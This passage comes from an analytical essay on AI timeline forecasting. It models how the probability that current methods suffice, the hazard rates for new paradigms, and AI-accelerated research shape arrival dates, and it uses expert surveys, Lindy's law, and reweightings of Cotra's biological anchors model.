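The survey most often contrasted with these high numbers comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In March 2025, it published a report by a panel of 24 researchers, along with a survey of its wider community. 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to produce AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun, who had said that just scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI, and contrasted it with the views of company leaders who expected AGI within a few years.

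The AAAI (2025) survey had 475 participants. About two thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about 20% were students. Participants chose which topics to answer questions on. Around 55% chose reasoning, for example, and 31% chose embodied AI, such as robots. If the share for AGI was between these, roughly 150 to 260 people answered the question, and the 76% represents about 110 to 200 of them. Those who answered were probably more interested in AGI than the other participants.

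The answers can't be turned into a value for p, because someone who gives scaling a 40% chance and someone who gives it 1% both belong in the 76%. If everyone in that group gave scaling a chance below 50% and everyone else gave it 50% or more, the average could be anything from about 12% to 62%.

More importantly, the question was about scaling up. Respondents who thought AGI would be a transformer with a better memory could have answered "very unlikely", because somebody would first have to invent that memory. "Current AI approaches" covers more than language models, but "scaling up" limits what developers may do with those approaches.

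### Other expert surveys

Wording has large effects even when researchers are asked about dates. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Economic and legal obstacles could delay automation after the technology exists, but 69 years would be a long delay. Researchers don't seem to have a single forecast that stays the same however the question is worded, so their answers to any one question about scaling deserve some caution.

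An older survey shows that expert opinion on methods varied widely before deep learning became dominant. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers and others which approaches on a list might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Respondents could choose more than one. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, published in 2016, reports that 47.9% chose cognitive science, 39.6% artificial neural networks, 37.3% faster hardware, and 35.5% large datasets, while 32.5% chose methods that were completely unknown at the time.

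The next decade's progress came largely from neural networks, hardware and data, to which the experts had given no special prominence. This makes expert opinion about methods harder to rely on. The experts might have been too ready to expect something unknown, or they might still prove right about it.

In 2025, experts still disagreed about what AI would be able to do. Since that summer, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters. It asked them how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the probability at about 81% and another quarter at 30%. On such questions, people with low forecasts often argue that language models are fundamentally incapable of the work and that it would take entirely new architectures.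 Those with high forecasts tend to expect incremental improvements and proof-checking tools to be enough.

The panel's eighth round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, covered when AGI might arrive and what factors would enable or block it. Those factors are more relevant to p than a date alone. But an expert who names a missing ability as the main obstacle may still think current methods will probably overcome it.

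### How the same person can give opposite answers

The AAAI respondents and the Metaculus forecasters answered within a few months of each other, so news about AI explains little of the difference between them. They could nonetheless have held the same view of AI. Suppose a researcher assumes that AGI will arrive, and divides her probability among the routes to it like this:

| What the first AGI will be | Her probability | Scaled-up current approach? | Transformer? | Deep learning? |
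|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's methods on a larger scale | 15% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A transformer with important new ideas | 36% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Another kind of deep network | 44% | No | No | Yes |
| Something outside deep learning | 5% | No | No | No |
| **Total for "yes"** | | **15%** | **51%** | **95%** |

The same forecaster could be sincere in telling the AAAI that scaling is unlikely to produce AGI, trading the transformer market at 51%, and entering 95% on Metaculus.

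Real researchers hold views like hers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines the current paradigm as training large transformers on human-generated data, fine-tuning them in several stages, and then freezing their parameters. It counts a line of research as an "evolution" of this paradigm if a large community is already pursuing it with leading models, and it states that some of these evolutions "will be necessary to reach human-level AGI". It classifies completely new architectures or training procedures as paradigm shifts, which would probably come only if the evolutions stopped producing progress. Someone who accepts this account would tell the AAAI that scaling alone won't work, but could still be confident that AGI will come from deep learning.

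Sarma and colleagues describe a camp in roughly this position. Its members think deep learning is a sound foundation but that AGI needs significant work beyond scaling. Some expect targeted improvements to be enough and AGI to arrive in the 2030s or 2040s, while others expect AGI to need more radical departures and to arrive later. LeCun belongs to this camp, so quoting him alongside the AAAI result does not undermine the 95%.

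The target may differ too. A platform has to define AGI by a test that somebody can check, and Sarma and colleagues point out that such a test is usually easier to meet than the broader idea experts have in mind. Current methods are more likely to be enough for an easier target.

Even so, some of the disagreement is probably real. AAAI also asked how much of a system would have to consist of symbolic techniques, such as explicit logic and rules, for it to reason at a human level. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least half, and 24.8% said at least three quarters. These respondents chose to answer questions about reasoning, and most said that it was relevant to their research, so they may have been unusually favourable to symbolic techniques. But someone who expects AGI to be at least half symbolic would find it hard to assign a 95% probability to AGI being "based on deep learning", even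 if Metaculus interpreted the phrase broadly.

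## Modelling when a missing insight arrives

If current methods are not enough, the date of TAI depends on F_new, the second curve in the two-branch formula. Forecasters have said little about its shape. Cotra assumed practically no TAI this century in her "none" case, and Patel expected a long wait without saying how long. Nobody can predict when the missing insight will arrive by extrapolating a trend, but simple models can show which assumptions imply a wait of seven years and which imply seventy.

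### The same chance every year

The simplest model gives the missing insight the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives. Statisticians call this yearly chance the hazard rate. If it is h, the probability that the insight arrives within t years is

G(t) = 1 − (1 − h)^t

If the missing insight has a 4% chance of arriving each year, the median wait is 17 years, because 0.96^17 is almost exactly one half. The 25th percentile is seven years and the 90th is 56. There is about a 5% chance that the insight is still missing in 2100.

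A rate of about 4% a year fits the history of the field if only the largest advances count. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists three of these in about 70 years: multi-layer networks, deep learning and the transformer. Adding reasoning models and chatbots trained with human feedback raises the rate to about 7% and lowers the median wait to between nine and ten years.

In this model, a failed search has no effect on the forecast. Someone who adopts 4% in 2026 and sees no new idea by 2046 should still expect to wait another 17 years. That seems wrong, since twenty years of failure would suggest that the idea is hard to find and that 4% was too high.

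### Lindy's law

Lindy's law is a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. Alexander applies it to the gaps between advances in AI. If the last comparable advance is a years old, the chance that the next one arrives within t years is

G(t) = t / (a + t)

This follows from assuming that today is a random moment in the gap between two advances. There is then a 50% chance that more than half the gap has passed, in which case less than a years remain. There is a 25% chance that more than three quarters of it has passed, in which case less than a/3 years remain. So a is the median wait and a/3 is the 25th percentile.

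The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the median wait for something equally important is nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. Deep learning was 16 years old, so the median wait for an advance as important as that is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it comes within just over five. Alexander concludes that people who think AGI needs another advance of this size still can't dismiss AGI as a distant problem. A 25% chance of finding the idea by about 2030 is not very different from what many believers in language models expect for AGI.

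The hazard rate under Lindy's law is 1/(a + t), so it falls as the wait gets longer. For a successor to the transformer, it starts at 11% a year and halves by 2035, because each year without a successor is evidence that the gap is long. This gives the forecast a heavier tail than a constant hazard rate of 4% a year does, even though its median is earlier. The chance that the next advance is still missing in 2100 is 11% counting from the transformer and 18% counting from deep learning.

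### More than one missing idea

If TAI needs two new ideas, and researchers can't look for the second until they have the first, the waits add up. If each idea has a 4% chance per year of being found once the search for it starts, the median wait is 42 years for two ideas and 67 years for three. The chance of finding two within 17 years is about 15%. If researchers can look for both at once, the median wait is 30 years, because they have to wait for the slower search.

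Alternative routes have the opposite effect. If either of two ideas would be enough, the combined annual hazard is nearly 8% and the median wait is between eight and nine years.

Forecasters seldom say which of these cases they mean. Hassabis's view that AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs is less precise than it sounds, because at this hazard rate the second breakthrough can add 25 years.

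### AI that speeds up the search

A 4% hazard means even odds of finding the insight after 17 years' worth of research at today's speed. If AI makes research faster, the field gets through that much research sooner. Suppose that research speed doubles every three years. The amount of research the field does in t years, measured in years at today's speed, is

S(t) = (3 / ln 2) · (2^(t/3) − 1)

This reaches 17 after about seven years, by which time research is running at five times today's speed.

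The calculation assumes that the hazard rises in proportion to research speed. It may rise more slowly, for example if many of the extra experiments test variations on the same few ideas. If the hazard grows only with the square root of speed, research has to become four times as fast to double the hazard. AI may also be unable to help find this kind of insight.

| Effect of research speed on the hazard | 25th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
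|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 years | 17 years | 56 years |
| Hazard grows with the square root of speed | 5 years | 9.5 years | 17.5 years |
| Hazard grows in proportion to speed | 4 years | 7 years | 11.5 years |

Accelerating research brings late arrival dates forward much more than early ones, because research has had little time to speed up in the first few years. Lifland suggests that unlimited coding labour might make research only about fifteen times faster. That limit hardly affects these medians, because research reaches only five to nine times today's speed by the median dates.

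Research may already be progressing faster than its historical rate. In November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) that the study found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, according to the same summary. Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if such acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

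If the factor of two applied fully to the missing insight, the annual hazard would already be 8%. With no further acceleration, the median wait would be about eight years, or five to 13 years across METR's interval. But METR measured how quickly capabilities improve, which can happen through better versions of known methods. In this branch those methods eventually fall short, so reaching their limit twice as fast might not bring the new idea any closer. The estimate is also hard to assess because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

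### From the idea to a full-scale system

Developers need time to turn a new idea into a full-scale system, so TAI would arrive some time after the idea is published. If this lag is L years, then F_new(t) = G(t − L), and every date moves L years later. A five-year lag raises the medians from 7, 9.5 and 17 years to 12, 14.5 and 22 years.

It took roughly five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT. Alexander expects a shorter lag next time, because developers spent most of those years scaling up, which they have now done. If someone invented a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly give it enough computation to train a model the size of a human brain.

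This argument is good for computation but weaker for the other things a new method would need, such as suitable data, training environments and engineers who know its quirks. Companies have also bought chips that suit today's networks, and a very different method might run badly on them. Byrnes counts seven years from the first language model papers to models that could pass doctoral exams, and those years included much more than buying chips.

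A company also has to want the idea, and it has little reason to while scaling still works, so a good idea could sit unused for years. Alexander expects companies to break through within a few months of a stall, which implies a very high hazard. A median wait of six months corresponds to a hazard of 75% a year, while his Lindy estimate for the transformer starts at 11%. The higher figure makes sense only if the missing idea is already among the proposals that companies have neglected. If it isn't, a stall would still draw more people into the search, but the search would take longer. For example, if the hazard is 4% a year for four years and then triples when scaling stalls, the median wait is about eight years from the start.

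### Which past advance to count from

Alexander's estimates depend on how large an advance AGI needs, which nobody knows. His own list supports very different answers.

| Last comparable advance | Age in 2026 | 25th percentile | Median | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 88% |
| Transformer | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 61% |
| Deep learning | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 47% |
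| Multi-layer networks | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 19% |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because deep learning is at least as important as the multi-layer network and came later. But someone who thinks AGI needs an idea more fundamental than anything since 1967 would have to use something like that row.

Lindy's law gives a forecast for anything with a starting date, however trivial. In *The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument*, Gwern (2025) applied it to mentions of the "Doomsday argument", itself an argument of this kind, on the forum LessWrong. There had been 44 mentions in 16 years, so the median forecast was that they would stop in 2041, with a 95% interval from late 2025 to 2649. Gwern jokingly concluded that AI timelines are long. The joke depends on an arbitrary reference class, but the wide interval comes from the rule itself. For the wait until a successor to the transformer,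 the 95% interval is about three months to 351 years.

A single forecast from the rule can be far off, as the history of AI shows. In 1968, a year after multi-layer networks, the rule would have given a median wait of one year for the next comparable advance, but deep learning took another 42. In 2009 it would have given a median wait of 42 years, and deep learning arrived in one. Both examples come from the ends of a gap between advances, where the rule always does badly. The rule is right on average over moments spread evenly through the gap, but this does not make a single forecast reliable.

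An advance's importance may also become clear only years later. The transformer was introduced for translation before it became the basis of chatbots. The next comparably important idea could already have been published, in which case the only remaining delay is the time it takes people to recognise its importance.

### Harder ideas left over

Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so the next one may take longer than the last. Alexander replies that fields usually gain researchers as they mature and that the two effects roughly cancel, so the time between advances stays about constant. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI systems are starting to add to that number. He therefore treats the estimate from Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait.

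The gaps between entries in his list get shorter, from 43 years before deep learning to two years before reasoning models. But the recent entries are smaller advances, and someone making the same list in 2056 might leave them out.

Whether the effects cancel depends on their relative speed. If research speed doubles every three years and the difficulty of finding the idea doubles every six, the hazard doubles every six years and the median is 9.5 years, the same as in the square-root case. If difficulty doubles every ten years and research gets no faster, the hazard halves every decade, which is fast enough that there is a more than 50% chance the idea never arrives. Calling Lindy's law an upper bound assumes that research effort will keep growing at least as fast as difficulty. That assumption has been safe recently, but it would fail if investment in AI fell after a stall.

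### When AI lacks what the search requires

The acceleration model treats research speed as independent of why current methods fail. But if finding the missing idea requires the ability that AI lacks in this branch, AI will help least with the research problem that matters most.

Commenters on Astral Codex Ten, the blog that published Alexander's essay, discussed two abilities of this kind. The first is continual learning. One reader cited Byrnes's argument that a model trained by imitation can't become a true continual learner, no matter how much reinforcement learning on checkable tasks its developers add afterwards. Another suspected that the obstacle is more practical than technical, since companies replace their models every few months and have little reason to keep training the old ones.

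The second ability is "hyperpolation", which means extending a pattern into a new dimension. Interpolation and extrapolation apply a pattern only to new points along dimensions that the data already cover. A commenter argued that the most original research depends on hyperpolation, that language models are systematically bad at it, and that scaling won't fix this. Someone else pointed out that people must also find hyperpolation harder than other kinds of generalisation, so models being bad at it would not by itself show that current methods are insufficient.

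A forecaster can include this dependence by splitting the branch again. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI can't help find the insight and the hazard stays at 4%, and a 50% chance that the hazard rises in proportion to research speed. The median wait is then about nine years, not much more than the seven years with full help, but the 90th percentile rises from 11.5 years to 39. If the chance that AI can't help is 80%, the median is 12 years and the 90th percentile is 51.

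That chance should be higher in the branch where deep learning fails than in general. Someone who takes a research speed from a forecast in which deep learning succeeds and applies it to this branch will usually expect the new idea too early.

### What AI contributed to AI research in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how the company's researchers use coding agents, has the clearest numbers on how much research AI can do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents' estimated success rate was 79% when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing the code that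 runs finished models for users.

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the increases don't isolate better AI. More importantly for the hazard, none of these tasks amounts to choosing what to investigate. Watching a training run is useful, but it doesn't produce a new paradigm. In OpenAI's data for January to August, agents took on more work at many stages of research but were still rarely used for high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. By its own account, OpenAI does not yet have a system that could set its own research questions. Its goal is to have one by March 2028, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

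The parts of research that AI doesn't accelerate can limit the overall speedup. Suppose that half the time needed to find a new learning method goes to coding and experiments, and half to deciding what to try. If AI makes the first half ten times faster and leaves the second unchanged, research becomes only 1.8 times faster overall. The hazard rises from 4% to about 7%, and the median falls from 17 years to nine. Even if coding and experiments were instantaneous, the hazard would only double, and the median would still be more than eight years.

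METR has tested judgement more directly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added open-ended tasks to METR's usual tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A plausible reason for the gap, given in the article, is that reinforcement learning works well when a program can check the answer but is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, as with a new research direction.

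Designing an evaluation is a small research task compared with inventing a learning method, so this result is evidence against assuming that insight speeds up as much as coding does. But the result covers only one task at one time, and models were also failing at many coding tasks two years earlier.

### New ideas in mathematics

Mathematics provides much stronger evidence that AI can have new ideas. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 AI-generated results on open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Subhash Khot's conjecture concerns systems of equations, each giving the difference between two unknowns. According to the conjecture, even if some solution satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies 1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

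Attempts to prove the conjecture relied on codes, which are ways of writing information redundantly so that a checker can test it by reading only a few symbols. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, described the construction at the centre of the AI's proof as a "completely new bizarre code" and said it was neither of the two she might have expected. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published these remarks in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She also thought the paper presenting the proof was terribly written.

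Moshkovitz then spent weeks studying the proof with Khot and others. By the time of her public lecture, which Aaronson describes in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026), she could show exactly where earlier attempts had got stuck and how the new code avoids their limitations. She summed up the innovation as "Hadamard with a noise test", Hadamard being one of the codes people had already tried. The construction is therefore new but recognisably related to existing work, like most human inventions.

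Other results in the release rely more on known ideas. The mathematician Roman Sauer found one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he called the solutions "deeply creative". Applying a known technique where nobody had thought to use it is a large part of research, and it might be all that a missing insight requires. The transformer, for example, took attention, an existing technique, and made it the main mechanism.

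*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. Counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by brute search, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models in November to prove the generalised Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable proof.

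Success rates are lower than the headlines suggest. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, a rate of 9%. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems the same 68 open problems, with $300 to spend on each and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the others solved none. But a low success rate matters little for finding a missing insight if attempts are cheap and someone can tell which one worked.

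### What carries over to learning methods

Thirty-two problems in six months is sixteen times the rate of the best earlier year. If AI raised the rate at which a missing insight arrives by the same factor, the median wait would fall from 17 years to about one, but there are good reasons to doubt that the increase would be that large.

Mathematicians had already stated the problems, but nobody can give an AI a precise statement of what deep learning lacks, and working that out may be most of the insight. A new learning method is also much harder to check than a proof. A proof assistant can confirm a formal proof without anyone having to understand it, but testing a learning method requires training a network and seeing whether it is capable. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's results used $100 to $1,000 of computation, so all 4,000 attempts would have cost at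 most about $4 million, far less than one training run for a leading model.

People were also close to some of the results. Three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone on the Unique Games problem when they heard rumours of the AI proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026). Another AI system settled one of Aaronson's conjectures in November, and he thinks people would very likely have proved it within some more years. These cases are good evidence that AI can speed up a search that is already going well, but weaker evidence that it can help when nobody knows where to look.

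AI developers can use a breakthrough sooner than mathematicians can, because they don't need to understand it first. They would immediately adopt an incomprehensible learning method if it trained better models, whereas mathematicians want to understand a proof, and an unreadable one leaves them with years of work.

The ability to invent a construction that experts had missed does carry over, at least when the goal is clear. This makes the 17-year case, in which AI contributes nothing, hard to defend unless the missing ability is one that mathematics doesn't require. Continual learning could be such an ability, since a model can prove a theorem without remembering it the next day. The seven-year case requires much more, because AI would have to speed up the choice of problem as much as the work on it. The square-root case lies between them and seems a more reasonable default, though no measurement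 supports that particular exponent.

Researchers can make the search more like mathematics by turning a suspected gap into a small test with a score, such as whether a network can keep learning new games without forgetting the old ones. AI could then try thousands of designs with little compute. But small tests may reject the right idea. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so an automated search that ranked designs by their results on small networks would have ranked the transformer far too low.

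## How the probability sets the median, the tail and the never-arrives share

A forecaster can calculate every date in the forecast from p and a waiting time for each branch. As long as p stays well above one half, changing it barely moves the median but can move the late dates by decades.

### A worked example

Suppose TAI has a constant chance of arriving each year in either branch. The median wait is five years if current methods are enough and 25 years if TAI needs a new paradigm. With a constant chance, the probability of still waiting halves over each median wait. After t years it is 2^(−t/5) in the first branch and 2^(−t/25) in the second, so the overall probability that TAI has not arrived is

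1 − F(t) = p · 2^(−t/5) + (1 − p) · 2^(−t/25)

The median is the time at which the probability that transformative AI has not yet arrived falls to 50%, and the 90th percentile is the time at which it falls to 10%. Neither has a simple formula, but trial and error finds both quickly. With p at 70%, the first branch contributes 35 percentage points after five years and the second 26, for a total of 61%, so the median is later. After 7.3 years they contribute about 25 points each, so that is the median. After 40.5 years the first branch contributes 0.3 points and the second 9.8, for a total of about 10%, so that is the 90th percentile. With p at 90%, the same steps give a median of 5.6 years and a 90th percentile of 21.6.

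If a new paradigm never arrives, only the first branch can produce TAI:

F(t) = p · (1 − 2^(−t/5))

If p is 70%, the overall probability of arrival reaches 50% when the probability within the first branch reaches 50/70, or 71%, which takes 5 · log₂(3.5) ≈ 9 years. The overall probability never exceeds 70%, so the forecast has no 90th percentile. If p is 50% or less, it has no median either.

| p | Median if a new paradigm takes 25 years | 90th percentile if it takes 25 years | Median if it never arrives | Never-arrives share |
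|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 years | 17 years | 5 years | 0% |
| 90% | 5.6 years | 22 years | 5.8 years | 10% |
| 70% | 7.3 years | 41 years | 9 years | 30% |
| 50% | 10 years | 58 years | None | 50% |
| 30% | 15 years | 70 years | None | 70% |
| 10% | 22 years | 79 years | None | 90% |

Lowering p from 90% to 70% adds less than two years to the median but 19 years to the 90th percentile. The two effects are more similar when p falls from 30% to 10%, which adds about seven years to the median and nine to the 90th percentile.

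The reason is easier to see for a small change. If p falls by a small amount Δ, the date at which the forecast reaches any given percentage moves later by about

Δ · [F_suffices(t) − F_new(t)] / f(t)

where f(t) is the forecast's probability of TAI per year around that date. With p at 90%, the gap in brackets is 40 percentage points at the median and 50 at the 90th percentile, so it makes little difference which date the forecaster looks at. But f(t) is about 6% a year at the median and only 0.8% a year at the 90th percentile. Taking one percentage point off p therefore delays the median by less than a month and the 90th percentile by almost eight months. Late in the forecast each year adds so little probability that it takes many years to make up a lost point.

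The 90th percentile can also be estimated from the second branch alone. With p at 70%, nearly all of the first branch has arrived by then, so the remaining 10% of the probability lies almost entirely in the second branch. That is a third of the branch's original 30%, and a quantity that halves every 25 years falls to a third in about 40 years. The 90th percentile therefore depends mostly on how long new paradigms take, while p determines how much of the second branch must have arrived by that date.

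If transformative AI never arrives in the second branch, the median becomes very sensitive to p as p approaches 50%. The median is 13 years when p is 60% and 28 years when p is 51%, and there is no finite median when p is 50%. Near 50%, two forecasters whose estimates of p differ by one percentage point could therefore report medians far enough apart to look like a deep disagreement.

### Reweighting Cotra's forecast

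In the biological anchors model, the "none of these" hypothesis serves as a second branch in which TAI doesn't arrive this century. Cotra gave it 10% but thought 25% might be defensible. Raising it to 25% leaves 75% for the other six hypotheses instead of 90%. If their relative weights stay the same, the probability of TAI by any given year this century is multiplied by 75/90, or about 0.83.

| | "None" at 10% | "None" at 25% |
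|---|---|---|
| TAI by 2031 | 10% | 8% |
| TAI by 2036 | 18% | 15% |
| TAI by 2050 | 46% | 38% |
| TAI by 2100 | 78% | 65% |
| No TAI by 2100 because none of the six hypotheses is right | 3% | 19% |
| No TAI by 2100 because the computation is still too expensive | 19% | 16% |

The new median is the date at which the original forecast reaches 60%, since 60% × 0.83 is about 50%. The original forecast gives 46% by 2050 and 50% by 2052. If it kept rising by two points a year, it would reach 60% in 2057. If it followed a straight line from its 2052 value to its 2100 value, it would reach 60% in 2069. The actual curve flattens gradually, so the new median should lie between 2057 and 2069.

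In Cotra's version, the weight on "none" falls over the century to only 3% by 2100. TAI has become affordable by then in about 80% of the other 97%, which gives the 78%. The reweighting puts less weight on the six hypotheses, so the unaffordable share shrinks slightly. "None" rises from about a seventh of the probability after 2100 to more than half.

The 65% depends on how quickly breakthroughs reduce the new, larger weight on "none". Simple scaling implies that it falls from 25% to about 19%. If it fell in the same proportion as Cotra's did, to 7.5%, the probability of TAI by 2100 would be 74%. If it did not fall at all, the probability would be 60%. So a forecaster who changes this weight also has to decide again how fast it declines, and that decision affects the probability about as much as changing the weight does.

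Lowering the weight on "none" raises the probability only a little. Even with no weight on "none", the probability of transformative AI by 2100 would be only about 80%, because the rest falls on amounts of computation that would still be unaffordable. The median would fall after 2100 only if the weight on "none" in that year were more than 37%.

Grilo and Holm (2022), in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, quote Cotra as saying that a probability of TAI anywhere from about 2% to 45% by 2036 might be defensible, and that she could imagine arriving at 60% to 90% for this century. Her most conservative plausible median was about 2090. Raising "none" to 25% brings the probability for 2100 most of the way down to her low figure of 60%. But it only lowers the probability for 2036 from 18% to 15%, still far above 2%, and it leaves the median at least 20 years earlier than 2090. Anyone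 who holds those conservative views must also expect slower growth in computation, or think that TAI requires more of it.

### Three conventions for the second branch

In the worked example, Cotra's convention corresponds to a new paradigm that never arrives, and Patel's much longer path corresponds to one that takes 25 years to arrive. Alexander's view that companies would quickly get past a stall can be represented by a median wait of seven years.

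In that case, p hardly matters. Lowering it from 90% to 50% raises the median only from 5.2 years to 5.9, and the 90th percentile from 17 years to 20. The second branch affects the 90th percentile more. With p fixed at 70%, the 90th percentile is 19 years if a new paradigm takes seven years and 41 if it takes 25, and it doesn't exist if one never comes.

In Cotra's model, the convention can reverse the effect of p. Her falling weight on "none" is a rough allowance for new ideas, so it makes sense to hold that weight fixed when modelling new ideas directly. The next table uses a fixed weight and assumes the search for a new paradigm starts in 2020.

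| If none of the six hypotheses is right | TAI by 2100, "none" at 10% | TAI by 2100, "none" at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| No TAI this century | 72% | 60% |
| New paradigm, median wait 25 years | 81% | 82% |
| New paradigm, median wait 7 years | 82% | 85% |

More doubt about the methods of 2020 lowers the probability by 12 percentage points under the first convention, which is Cotra's own, but raises it slightly under the other two. The six hypotheses put TAI around the middle of the century and leave a fifth of their probability after 2100, so a new paradigm that takes 25 years is faster than waiting for computation to become affordable. With "none" at 25%, switching from Cotra's convention to either of the others adds 22 to 25 points, about twice the 12-point drop.

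A forecast should not have TAI arriving sooner if today's methods are not enough than if they are. If a new idea could produce TAI within 25 years when the methods of 2020 are not enough, researchers might well also find that idea when those methods are enough, and use it because it is cheaper. Under the possibility claim, those futures belong in the first branch, so its dates should move earlier. Cotra's model leaves them out, which matters little as long as "none" also contains no new ideas. A forecaster who makes the second branch more optimistic has to revise the first one as well.

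### Other reasons for a long tail

A forecaster who is certain that current methods are enough can produce the same forecast as one who puts the probability at 70%. Suppose she expects a median wait of five years at normal speed, but sees a 30% chance that regulation, war or a collapse in investment will slow progress to a fifth of that speed, making the median wait 25 years. Her forecast then matches every date in the 70% row of the first table, including the 90th percentile of 41 years.

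Slower growth in computation also lengthens the tail of a forecast, as it does in the AI Futures Project's model, and the effect can be large. Superforecasters in one tournament forecast some of Cotra's inputs, such as the price of computation and the cost of the largest training run. With those inputs and her weights unchanged, her model gives about 20% by 2050 instead of 46%, and 61% by 2100. Someone who saw only the 61% and attributed it to the weight on "none" would infer a weight of about 30%, when the actual weight was 10%.

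In an experiment in *Biological Anchors*, the median gets later even though p goes up. Alexander gave five of the six hypotheses 20% each, which leaves 0% for "none". He also cut the most anyone would spend on a training run from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, lowered economic growth from 3% to 2%, and assumed that the price of computation halves every three and a half years instead of every two and a half. He partly offset these changes by assuming that algorithms improve faster than Cotra had assumed. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065.

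Regulation is harder to put into a model, and some forecasters exclude it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming nobody substantially slows development on purpose. A 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent this would lower the midpoint of their range from 50% to 35%. They call for a pause or a slower pace in the same post, so they are forecasting a future they hope to avoid. Dropping the assumption would lengthen the forecast's tail but leave p unchanged.

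Hobbhahn accounted for wars, pandemics and economic disruption by adjusting the weights in Cotra's model. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he explains that he had no better place to put them, and tells readers to ignore the weights and look only at the final distribution. A value for p taken from his weights would partly reflect how likely he thought these disruptions were.

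The choice of target also widens a forecast's range of dates. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines researchers' answers about machines that can do every task with their answers about machines that can do every occupation, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A respondent who is certain that scaling will produce TAI could still give late dates for automating the last occupations.

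### Working backwards from a published forecast

A 2026 forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute includes enough dates to try the calculation in reverse. Between 20 April and 11 May, the institute asked its panel when more than half of the panellists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would reach this majority before 2100. Assuming it does, the median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

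Those dates leave out the futures without AGI. Multiplying their probabilities by 80% to include those futures gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. The overall median is therefore around 2057 rather than 2050. This is only an approximation because it treats the median answers as if they came from one person, and the expert who gave the median date may not be the one who gave the median 80%.

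Very different values of p fit these numbers.

| AGI by | Panel | p = 100%, constant chance each year, median wait 32 years | p = 80%, no new paradigm before 2100 | p = 50%, new paradigm possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 25% | 80% × 25% = 20% | Half of 36% + half of 4% = 20% |
| 2050 | 40% | 41% | 80% × 50% = 40% | Half of 66% + half of 14% = 40% |
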